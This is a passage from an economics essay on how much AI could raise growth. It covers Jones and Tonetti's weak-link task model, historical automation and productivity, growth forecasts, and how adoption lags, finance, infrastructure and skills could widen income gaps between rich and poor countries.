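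In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Stanford growth economist Charles Jones compares production to a chain. His main example, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, the rubber seals between two of its parts, had become brittle in cold weather. Better engines or computers would not have saved it.

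Jones applies the same idea to computing. A person with a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Output when half the tasks become free

In the earlier task model, output was the geometric mean of the amounts done, which means an elasticity of substitution of one. Under that formula, an unlimited amount of any single task would make total output unlimited. That can't be right, because free typing doesn't build houses. Economists who want to model weak links choose an elasticity below one and use a more general formula:

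Y = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the amount done of each task and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies so that 1/Y is the average of 1/x.

Take an economy with ten tasks and 100 workers, ten on each task, and let each worker do one unit of work a day. Every x is 10, so output is 10. Now suppose machines do five of the tasks in unlimited quantities. For those five, 1/x falls to zero:

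1/Y = (5 × 0 + 5 × 1/10) ÷ 10 = 1/20

Output doubles to 20, and 50 workers have nothing to do. If they all move to the five tasks that machines can't do, each of those tasks has 20 workers:

1/Y = (5 × 0 + 5 × 1/20) ÷ 10 = 1/40

Output is now 40, four times its starting level, and no further improvement in the machines can raise it. Output would still be 39 if the machines, instead of being unlimited, did only a hundred times as much as the workers they replaced.

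If machines do a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantities, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when the displaced workers stay idle, and (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) when they move to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity | Half the tasks free, workers stay idle | Half the tasks free, workers move | Share of tasks that must become free for ten times the output, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
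| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 68% |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 44% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | Any |

Even with weak links, output could rise tenfold without full automation, but this requires machines that do most tasks almost for free and displaced workers who can do the rest. An accountant who can't wire a house or look after a patient can't ease a shortage of electricians or nurses. If no displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, machines would have to take over more than 99% of tasks for output to rise tenfold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

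### Free software and free office work

The same sum works for a real economy if each task is weighted by its share of spending. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would cut the total of 1/x by 2%, so output would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2%. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this example in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to show how little an enormous improvement in one activity can add. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is under 1%.

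Jones and Tonetti then consider a much larger case, in which machines do unlimited quantities of all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Workers earn about two-thirds of US GDP. If half of this pays for cognitive work, output would rise by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5.

These figures underestimate the eventual effect of free cognitive work, because the office workers stay idle in the calculation. If there were as many office workers as manual workers, and they all took up manual work and did it equally well, output would rise by 48% at an elasticity of 0.3 and double at 0.5. Few people could change jobs that easily, so the actual gain probably lies between these figures and the earlier ones.

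The calculation also assumes that the uses of software stay the same. If software cost nothing, firms would use it for work that involves no software today, and its 2% share of GDP does not measure how much of that work there is. Jones and Tonetti's own historical study, described below, attributes most US productivity growth to machines taking on new tasks.

### Spending moves to whatever stays costly

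In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet still needs four players, as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need far fewer workers for each car or shirt. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or people would stop becoming musicians. So concerts become more expensive compared with shirts, and a growing share of spending goes to the work that machines have improved least. In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones applies this to AI, saying that essential, scarce tasks take a large share of GDP.

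In the ten-task economy, workers earn half of all income from five of the tasks. If machines took over those five and did a hundred times as much of each, they would earn only about 2% of all income at an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling the machines' output again would then raise total output by only 1%.

Something like this has already happened with computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. Firms bought vastly more computing power, but its price fell even faster. An elasticity below one implies this pattern, which is good evidence that ordinary computing has not been able to substitute for most other work.

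Past data on computing are weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system can sometimes take over a customer call, which a spreadsheet cannot do. The published series also covers only the early part of the boom in AI data centres. If computing's share of income rose for years while its price kept falling, that would suggest AI replaces other inputs more easily than earlier computers did.

### How much past growth came from automation

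Jones and Tonetti ask how much of US growth since 1950 came from machines taking over tasks. They study growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra machines and extra hours of work do not explain. In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

To measure automation, they had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks each industry needs and estimate which ones machines were doing in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

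The rest is arithmetic. Output per unit of labour, after an adjustment for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. As machines took tasks over, the same workers concentrated on fewer tasks, and at an elasticity of 0.3 this alone raised the figure by 1.7% × 1.43, or 2.4% a year. (The 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3).) That leaves about −0.1% a year for everything else, including people getting better at their tasks. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so

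TFP growth = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2%

where 3.6% is how much faster machines improved each year than people did. A college graduate without a computer probably can't write essays much better than a 1950 graduate could, Jones and Tonetti suggest, while machines have improved enormously.

Replacing a worker with a machine does not raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have.

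Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines would still have improved at their historical rate, but only on the tasks they were already doing. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvement in the machines would have had little effect. At least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. In the same exercise for single industries, stopping automation in 1987 removes 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computers.

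The 87% falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1. An error in ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate would matter much more. If that estimate were twice the true rate, machines' measured advantage over people would shrink from at least 3.6% a year to at least 0.1%, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much. No one has checked the ChatGPT estimates against a count made by people. Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve them.

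### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines more than people, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti assume roughly the same returns to research as Erdil and Besiroglu.

In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have since 1950 in US private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the US computer industry, where the gap has been 9.5 points.

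| | History continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 1.13 times in 2060 | 2.4 times in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | Growth explodes, but well after 2100 | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

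Infinite income is impossible, like the singularity in the last section. In the last row, weak links limit growth. Once machines do everything else almost for free, output can grow only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do, a rate Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They suggest that people may keep some work for several decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom.

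If past trends continue, growth over the next 75 years will be almost the same whether machines eventually do 97% of tasks or all of them, and the paths will diverge only later. Jones and Tonetti can therefore be cautious about this century without ruling out an eventual growth explosion.

In the computer-industry simulation, growth was 4.2% a year at the start, around 2020, about twice the long-run US rate. The real economy is therefore already behind this path and would need to catch up for growth to explode around 2060.

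Whether growth explodes depends on a single number, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

The 3% is the economy's initial growth, including population growth. If Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating. Φ is close to one with an automation rate of 1.7% (0.95 in the full calculation) and about two with the computer industry's rate of 4%.

If Φ were 0.95, growth in the model would eventually settle at 19% a year, but getting there would take far longer than a century. At 0.90, it would settle at 9%. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the 1.43 would become 2 and Φ would be about 1.3, enough for a growth explosion even if past trends continued. The estimates are not nearly accurate enough to tell whether Φ is above or below one for the US economy.

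The paper is preliminary, and its estimates changed during 2026. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people, and that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later TFP growth. A summary of a February webinar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The March version reduces the gap between machines and people to at least three points and gives the 87% figure used here.

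January's simulation had output 19% above trend in 2060, compared with 13% in March's. The January results roughly match those the March version reports for an elasticity of 0.5, so much of the change probably comes from the choice of elasticity. Slides for a talk Jones gave in May use newer figures, with output 15% above trend in 2060 if history continues, and growth of 13% a year by 2040 in the computer-industry case.

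### Looking for signs of a singularity

Some economists have looked in economic statistics for early signs of a growth explosion, or singularity. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, lists what should happen to prices, investment and incomes as a singularity approaches. He concluded that one was not near. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes several of his tests, using an earlier version of the paper.

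| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Machinery and software get cheaper, relative to wages, at an accelerating rate | They didn't |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | It didn't |
| Capital's share of income heads towards 100% | It was rising, but modestly |
| Information assets such as software make up more and more of the capital stock | Their share was rising, but was only 6% or 7% |

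Two of these tests point towards a singularity, but one many decades away. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the result to mean there will be no singularity before 2100.

Nordhaus's data predate today's AI systems, so they show that no growth explosion had begun by then, but not whether one is coming. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of continuing history, an economy heading for an explosion and one heading for stagnation look the same for 75 years. Capital's share of US business income has also kept rising, from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

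Productivity statistics have not settled the matter since then. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a February review from the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research centre, reports that economists disagree about why gains from AI are hard to see. Some think the economy is still adjusting, because firms need time to reorganise their work and statisticians to measure the results.

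AI's effect on TFP growth is even harder to detect because it is likely to be smaller than the normal variation in that growth, which often changes by a percentage point or more year to year. If AI added 0.1 points to annual growth, the effect would be hidden by that variation for decades. An increase of 0.7 points would probably take several years to show up clearly.

### Forecasts for the next ten to fifteen years

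Forecasts for the near future differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who change some of his inputs and get 0.7 points.

Much of the gap between forecasts comes from their different assumptions. The International Center for Law and Economics names three that matter most: the share of tasks AI affects, how quickly firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes that make it useful. Acemoglu expects smaller gains from hard tasks, which need judgment about a particular situation, than from tasks that are easy for AI to learn because anyone can check the result.

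In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but say this isn't a forecast. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The typical answer in every group was growth of 2.5% a year.

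The table below compares these forecasts with Anthropic's three scenarios, which Jones helped to write. The last two columns assume that US output would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that each rate, once reached, lasts.

| Source | Estimate | Growth a year | Years to ten times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year | Under 2.1% | Over 110 |
| Anthropic, modest scenario | Under half a point of extra growth by 2030 | Under 2.5% | Over 93 |
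| Karger and colleagues' survey | 2.5% growth a year | 2.5% | 93 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points of extra TFP growth a year | 2.7% | 86 |
| Anthropic, substantial scenario | Twice the normal growth rate | 4% | 59 |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% growth a year | 4% to 5% | 47 to 59 |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 15% growth a year by 2030 | 15% | 16 |

The figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel are slightly too low, because higher productivity would also lead firms to invest more. The rate over fifty years may also be higher or lower than the rate over ten.

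In Anthropic's scenarios, AI does 4% of all work by 2030 in the modest case, 12% in the substantial case and nearly a third in the extreme case, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If the economy can add capital only half as easily as assumed, the extreme scenario's gain in 2030 falls from 32% to 21%, according to The State of AI, an online newsletter.

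Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. For people to be twice as rich by then, growth must be 4.7% a year. For them to be ten times as rich, it must be 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today.

They accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and that standard theory allows growth to follow. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would need all of the following to happen:

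- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of moving their money to human services or scarce goods.
- Someone is able to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The fifth condition is stricter than it needs to be. In Korinek and Suh's model, once machines can do every task and their owners reinvest heavily, growth reaches 18% a year with no improvement in technology. But full automation is a much stronger version of the first condition, so this result doesn't apply if only some tasks are automated by 2040.

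Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't. Each side breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20%. MacAskill's side need only think the chance is somewhat higher than that, so the bet doesn't show that they consider explosive growth probable.

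### Capability, timing and elasticity

Cunningham replies that economists who stress weak links have assumed a world without AGI. He defines AGI as a machine that can do every task any person can, including physical tasks. By that definition, once AGI arrives, no task remains that only people can do, so there is no weak link of this kind. He asks why these economists are so confident that AGI is decades away.

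Jones and Tonetti don't really disagree with Cunningham's logic, since growth also explodes in their model when machines can do every task. They differ from Cunningham on what machines will be able to do and by when. Acemoglu seems to share their view. He told Fortune (2026) in June that for really large productivity gains "we really, really need something close to AGI", and he does not expect improvements to current systems alone to produce it.

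Others accept Jones's account but dispute its timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%, compared with 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest case. He thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

Slow adoption would delay fast growth by only a few years if AGI doubled possible output every year. Cunningham supposes that firms close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in about 20 years. After five years of doubling, possible output would be 32 times its starting level, and 3.5% of the gap would be more than the whole economy produced at the start. Whether possible output would double every year depends on how capable AI becomes.

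Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Their survey asked experts to imagine rapid progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can find their way around any home. According to Cunningham, who finds the forecast hard to believe, experts expected this to add about 1.5% to growth up to 2050, compared with slow progress.

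He has a point. If the figure means 1.5 percentage points a year, output in 2050 would be about 45% higher than under slow progress. In the ten-task economy, at the low elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by 45% if machines did only about a quarter of the tasks in unlimited quantities and the displaced workers moved to other tasks. If none of them could move, machines would have to do nearly 60% of the tasks. Both shares are a good deal less than "most" tasks.

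The experts may have had reasons that this calculation leaves out. A robot that can do a job won't replace a worker until it costs less, and 2026 estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. Firms also need years to build the machines. A survey question about "most" tasks also allows for weak links, which greatly affect the answer if displaced workers can't do that work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model of AI improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. He argues that companies would instead aim research at the bottlenecks, because removing them would make the most money. He also thinks the model should treat ideas about AI separately, so that AI could improve itself, and allow for digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

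Aiming research at bottlenecks would bring the growth explosion forward if research can remove them. Adding digital workers changes less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any task where machines are good enough. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they can do the tasks that hold output back.

Coey's strongest objection is that Jones and Tonetti take their values from decades of data that mostly predate modern AI. If AI makes it easier to find and combine existing ideas, the returns to research may rise. He admits that he has not modeled these changes, though the model by Davidson and colleagues in the last section treats AI research separately.

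People may also choose to reserve some tasks for humans. Many would pay more for a human teacher, therapist or musician even if a machine did the job just as well. Cunningham replies that for 200 years people have mostly done the opposite, buying furniture from catalogues and listening to recorded music instead of hiring local craftsmen and players. Even if he is wrong, such preferences would limit measured growth more than the supply of food, medicine or building materials. A rich country that spent most of its money on services performed by people could grow slowly while its factories and farms produced far more than they do today.

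The third source of disagreement is the elasticity. For Nordhaus, the key question for a singularity was how easily information can replace ordinary inputs. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 matches the average in a 2022 review of studies that measure how easily machines replace workers. Two other studies, from 2021 and 2025, find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks as prices change, so the elasticity between fixed tasks should be lower.

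All of these elasticity estimates are below one, which strongly supports the idea that weak links exist. But they come from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices. If an hour of machine work became a hundred times cheaper, firms would redesign whole products and workplaces around it, and nobody has been able to measure the elasticity under those conditions. Free cognitive work would raise output by 19% if the elasticity were 0.3, but would more than triple it if the elasticity were 0.75.

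## How long machines take to reach poor countries

Faster growth in rich countries would help poor ones only once the machines, or the goods they make, arrived there, which is step 4 of the argument. A frontier economy, such as the United States, uses the most productive technology available. The adoption lag is the number of years by which another country trails the frontier in putting a technology to productive use. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than in the nineteenth century, but poor countries still use them far less than rich ones do.

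### Arrival and use

The economists Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri measured how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries. In their 2018 paper, they count the years from each technology's invention to its arrival in each country. Latham-Proença uses their figures for three recent technologies to compare the tenth of countries that adopted fastest with the tenth that adopted slowest.

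| Technology | Years to arrive, fast adopters | Years to arrive, slow adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Personal computers | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phones | 11 | 19 | 8 |

Across all 25 technologies, the average lag after invention was 42 years. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, on AI in developing countries, gives longer lags but the same downward trend. It says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. The two sources evidently define arrival differently.

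A technology can arrive in a country without being widely used. A country with a few hundred tractors counts as having them, though most of its farmers may still dig by hand. So Comin and Mestieri also estimated how heavily each country used a technology after it arrived. On average, countries outside the West used technologies 47% as much as Western countries did. This gap widened over the two centuries while the arrival lags shrank, and Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to the widening gap.

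AI seems to be following the same pattern. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. By April 2025, however, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to the World Bank. These estimates come from website visits, which can count a person once for each device they use, so the figure for rich countries is probably too high. But a smaller share of people in poor countries use the internet, so the gap is wider across whole populations than among internet users.

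The World Bank surveyed firms in the United States and six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand). Among firms with at least 20 workers, the gap between the United States and the others was 6 percentage points for ordinary digital tools such as websites and spreadsheets, 24 points for using any AI, and 48 points on an index of how advanced their AI use was. The survey left out farms, informal businesses and firms with fewer than five workers. Most extremely poor people work in those places, so the gap for them is probably larger.

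### How a cost disadvantage becomes a delay

Latham-Proença derives the lag from his task model, in which firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Machines get cheaper every year, so firms eventually automate every task, but they do so later in countries where machines cost more to run or wages are lower.

Suppose a machine costs $50,000 and lasts ten years (the figures are illustrative). A firm in a rich country borrows the money at 5% and repays about $6,500 a year. With reliable power and spare parts, the machine runs 5,000 hours a year, so it costs about $1.30 an hour. A firm in a poor country borrows at 15% and repays about $10,000 a year. Power cuts and slow repairs limit the machine to 3,000 hours a year, so it costs about $3.30 an hour, roughly 2.6 times as much.

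Now suppose that people in the poor country do the same amount of work for a quarter of the cost. This compares the cost of the finished work, since a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also process fewer accounts a year. The machine is 2.6 times as expensive and the people are a quarter of the price, so the poor country's disadvantage is 2.6 × 4, or roughly tenfold. Latham-Proença's formula for the lag is

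D = h × log₂(R)

where D is the lag in years, h is the time machine costs take to halve, and R is the disadvantage. The logarithm counts how many halvings it takes to overcome the disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage needs 3.3 halvings, and if each takes three years, the lag is ten years.

| Time for machine costs to halve | Threefold disadvantage | Tenfold disadvantage | Thirtyfold disadvantage |
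|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 years | 4.8 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 6 years | 9.5 years | 20 years | 29 years |

The first row roughly matches how fast the price of AI software has fallen for a fixed test score. At that pace, even a thirtyfold disadvantage would delay software by little more than a year. Robots and tractors are unlikely to get cheaper nearly as fast, so most of the delay would be in physical work, which makes up most of the work in poor countries.

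Cheap labour and poor infrastructure both lengthen the lag, but they are different problems. If the firm in the example could borrow at 5% and had reliable power, its disadvantage would fall to fourfold and its lag to six years. The remaining six years come from low labour costs, and a government that subsidised machines to eliminate that lag would be paying firms to replace workers with more expensive machines.

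Latham-Proença can't measure the disadvantage directly, so he takes his central estimate of ten years mainly from Comin and Mestieri's work. He starts with six to eight years for the machines to arrive and adds a few years for slower, lighter use. He thinks 15 or 20 years is quite possible.

### What a ten-year delay costs

To see how a delay becomes an income gap, imagine two versions of the same developing economy. AI raises growth in one of them straight away, and gives the other exactly the same boost ten years later. By the time both have the full boost, they are growing at the same rate, but the first has had the equivalent of ten extra years of it. Its income is larger by a factor of

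e^(B × D)

where B is the full boost to annual growth and D is the lag. In Latham-Proença's central case, growth at the frontier rises from 2% a year to 18%, Korinek and Suh's benchmark for full automation, so B is 0.16. With a lag of ten years, the gap is e^1.6, or 4.95. The table shows how much it depends on the boost.

| Boost to annual growth | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
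| 16 points (machines take over all remaining human tasks) | 2.2 times | 4.95 times | 25 times |
| 5.7 points (machines take over half of them) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 points (top of Moll and Imas's range) | 1.16 times | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.04 times | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |

With a 3-point boost to growth, a ten-year delay leaves the country's income about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. That's a serious loss, but much smaller than the four-fifths lost in the central case. So the size of the loss in Latham-Proença's result comes mostly from his assumption about growth, which many economists reject for the reasons in the last section.

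The gap is between the delayed country and the same country without the delay, and even the delayed country gets much richer. By his equations, average income in the developing world outside China would rise from $4,200 to about $21,800 in 25 years with the delay, compared with about $7,800 if AI had no effect on growth and about $108,000 with immediate adoption. The central case is extreme, since output per person in the United States would rise about 23-fold over the same 25 years.

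Latham-Proença's essay for Coefficient Giving estimates that 5.4 billion people would miss out on about $1.2 quadrillion of income over 25 years, in present value at a 4% discount rate. That is more than $200,000 each, and the total is roughly eleven times the world's annual output. The essay values each year taken off the lag at $42.6 trillion.

Besides the ten-year lag, the estimate assumes that automation at the frontier takes 15 years and eventually covers every task, including physical work. It also assumes that the poor country later gets the same boost in full. The model leaves out trade, migration, capital flows between countries and the ownership of AI. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet". If machines took over only half of the remaining human tasks, his measure of lost welfare, which gives more weight to an extra dollar for a poorer person, would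 fall by nearly two-thirds.

The assumption of a pure delay may fit history least well. Comin and Mestieri found that many countries kept using technologies less intensively long after they arrived. If machines in a poor country took over half of the remaining tasks and then stopped, growth there would settle at 7.7% a year in this model, against 18% at the frontier. The income gap would then widen by a factor of 2.8 every decade, which no fixed delay could describe.

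### Why poor countries might not catch up later

A fivefold gap would matter less if it closed quickly. Coefficient Giving's essay considers four things that could happen after the frontier finishes automating:

- Growth stays high everywhere and the gap stays at about fivefold.
- The boost fades at the frontier first, and poor countries catch up while theirs lasts.
- Growth at the frontier keeps accelerating, and so does the gap.
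- Poor countries grow faster than rich ones, and the gap closes while growth is still high.

Standard growth theory gives some support to the last outcome. A country with few machines should gain more from each additional one, so it should attract investment and grow faster. But in a fully automated economy this advantage disappears, because the hundredth machine adds as much as the first.

Latham-Proença argues that poor countries would catch up only if growth came from ideas they can copy for free. Machines have to be bought from their owners and shipped. He thinks most of the gains during the transition would come from machines, so he doesn't expect the gap between rich and poor countries to close by itself.

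The historical record supports his view for the poorest countries. In 1800, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. China shows that a poor country can catch up. Its output per person grew by 5.3% a year between 2016 and 2024, compared with 1.9% in the United States. But many poor countries don't catch up, and in Sub-Saharan Africa output per person fell by 0.3% a year over the same period.

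Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, thinks even a ten-year lag is too hopeful. Many countries still don't have reliable electricity or make good use of computers, generations after the leading economies did. The few that caught up used low wages to win export orders and reinvested the earnings in machinery. If robots do the low-wage work, other countries may not be able to do the same. Latham-Proença agrees that his model is probably too optimistic on this point.

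Others think AI could shorten the lag by supplying missing expertise. A Nigerian company that lacks the engineers to run a chemical plant might be able to run one with an AI system's advice. Latham-Proença sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it outweighs expensive finance, low wages, missing infrastructure and an economy made up mostly of physical work.

Latham-Proença's argument depends heavily on capable robots. If AI automated office work but robots stayed clumsy, poor countries could specialise in physical goods for export, since they have plenty of young workers. He concedes that his main point would then matter much less. The humanoid robots at work in 2026 still do only a few narrow jobs, so this is a real possibility for at least the next several years.

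### When savings leave for richer countries

In Latham-Proença's model, the worst outcome for a poor country is that the benefits arrive late. Benzell and Ye (2024) find in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* that a poor country's growth could also slow in the meantime. Their simulation covers more than 150 countries in 17 regions. People in the model work, save and retire, and firms choose between the old technology and a new one that needs more capital and less labour.

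In the main scenario, technology advances ten times as fast as usual, as measured by the fall in labour's share of US income. Capital's share rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. The effects spread in four steps.

1. Firms in countries with expensive labour and cheap capital, such as the United States, adopt the new technology at once and need a great deal of investment.
2. People expect to be richer later, so they save less now.
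3. With more demand for savings and fewer savings available, interest rates rise around the world.
4. Firms in countries with cheap labour can't justify buying the new machines at those rates, and investors move their money to the countries that are automating.

By 2050, US output is 71% higher than it would otherwise have been, according to the paper's summary (75% in the results section), but world output is almost unchanged. If the United States would otherwise have produced a fifth of the world's output, its gain alone would add 14% to the total, so output in the rest of the world must be about 18% lower. China doesn't adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, and world output rises strongly only after the middle of the century.

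The scenario is much milder than Latham-Proença's. US output is 71% higher after 26 years, which amounts to about two extra percentage points of growth a year. In it, the machines also depend on a limited supply of world savings for decades. If robots could build more robots as quickly as Binder estimates, the shortage of capital would probably end much sooner. Saving also falls only if households foresee the boom and spend in advance, which many may not do.

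Tadepalli (2026), a former development economist who now works on AI safety, thinks a wave of profitable AI investment in rich countries could cause a debt crisis in poor countries before AI brings them much benefit. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, he argues that poor countries' governments would have to borrow at higher rates because they would be competing with AI companies for lenders' money. If a government had debts equal to 60% of its country's output and its average interest rate rose by three percentage points, its annual interest bill would rise by 1.8% of output, and it would have to cut spending, raise taxes or default. The full increase would arrive only as old loans came due. Tadepalli offers his argument as a rough explanation and says he struggles to understand international macroeconomics.

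### Power, data and skilled staff

A machine is useful only alongside what economists call its complements, such as electricity, finance, data, and people who know how to use it. According to *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for a World Bank report, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. A free AI tutor would achieve little in those schools until they had reliable power and internet.

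Data centres are even scarcer. According to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026), developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than 0.1%. This may matter less than it seems, because people can use data centres in other countries over the internet, though they still need local power and an internet connection.

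Skilled knowledge workers are another complement to AI. Daniel Björkegren points out in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) that they make up fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 41% in high-income countries. Companies in rich countries are adding AI to the jobs of managers, analysts and programmers they already employ, and a country with few such workers has far fewer jobs to add it to.

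The other complement to AI is data. An AI system can help a shop manage its stock only if someone records what the shop sells. Many markets, clinics and schools in poor countries keep few digital records, so AI systems there have little data to use.

Björkegren doubts that intelligence is what poor farmers most lack. He writes that if millions of data scientists went to help smallholder farms, the returns would probably be small, because other things hold agriculture back. This is the weak-link argument again, applied to a single farm, where good advice about fertiliser does not help if the farmer can't afford any.

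But his essay also argues that AI might help poor countries more if it can do a whole job, because AI that only helps skilled workers mainly benefits countries that have them. An entrepreneur with little schooling could then ask for a complete marketing plan. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, so competent automated medical advice would fill a much larger gap in Kenya.

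In an experiment in Kenya, small business owners got access to an AI adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well did better, and those whose businesses were struggling did worse. The World Bank reports that the struggling owners tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the successful ones asked for more specific advice and used it well. A better adviser might have asked the right questions itself, so the result may not apply to future systems.

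Good management is linked to AI use in larger firms too. In the World Bank's survey of six developing countries, firms with above-average management practices were 17% more likely to use AI. The survey doesn't show whether good management leads to AI use or whether both come from something else, such as educated owners.

The size of the gap in AI use also suggests that complements matter. ChatGPT has a free version, so its price can't explain much of the difference between countries. The mix of jobs can't explain much of it either. Internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, but the share of jobs involving work that AI could do is only about three times as high.

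An International Monetary Fund working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (2026), concludes that governments should help firms and workers learn to use AI productively, as well as giving them access to it. In the formula for the lag, each improvement in how productively a country uses AI lowers its disadvantage. At a three-year halving time, the machines arrive three years sooner each time the disadvantage halves.

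### Estimates for the next ten years

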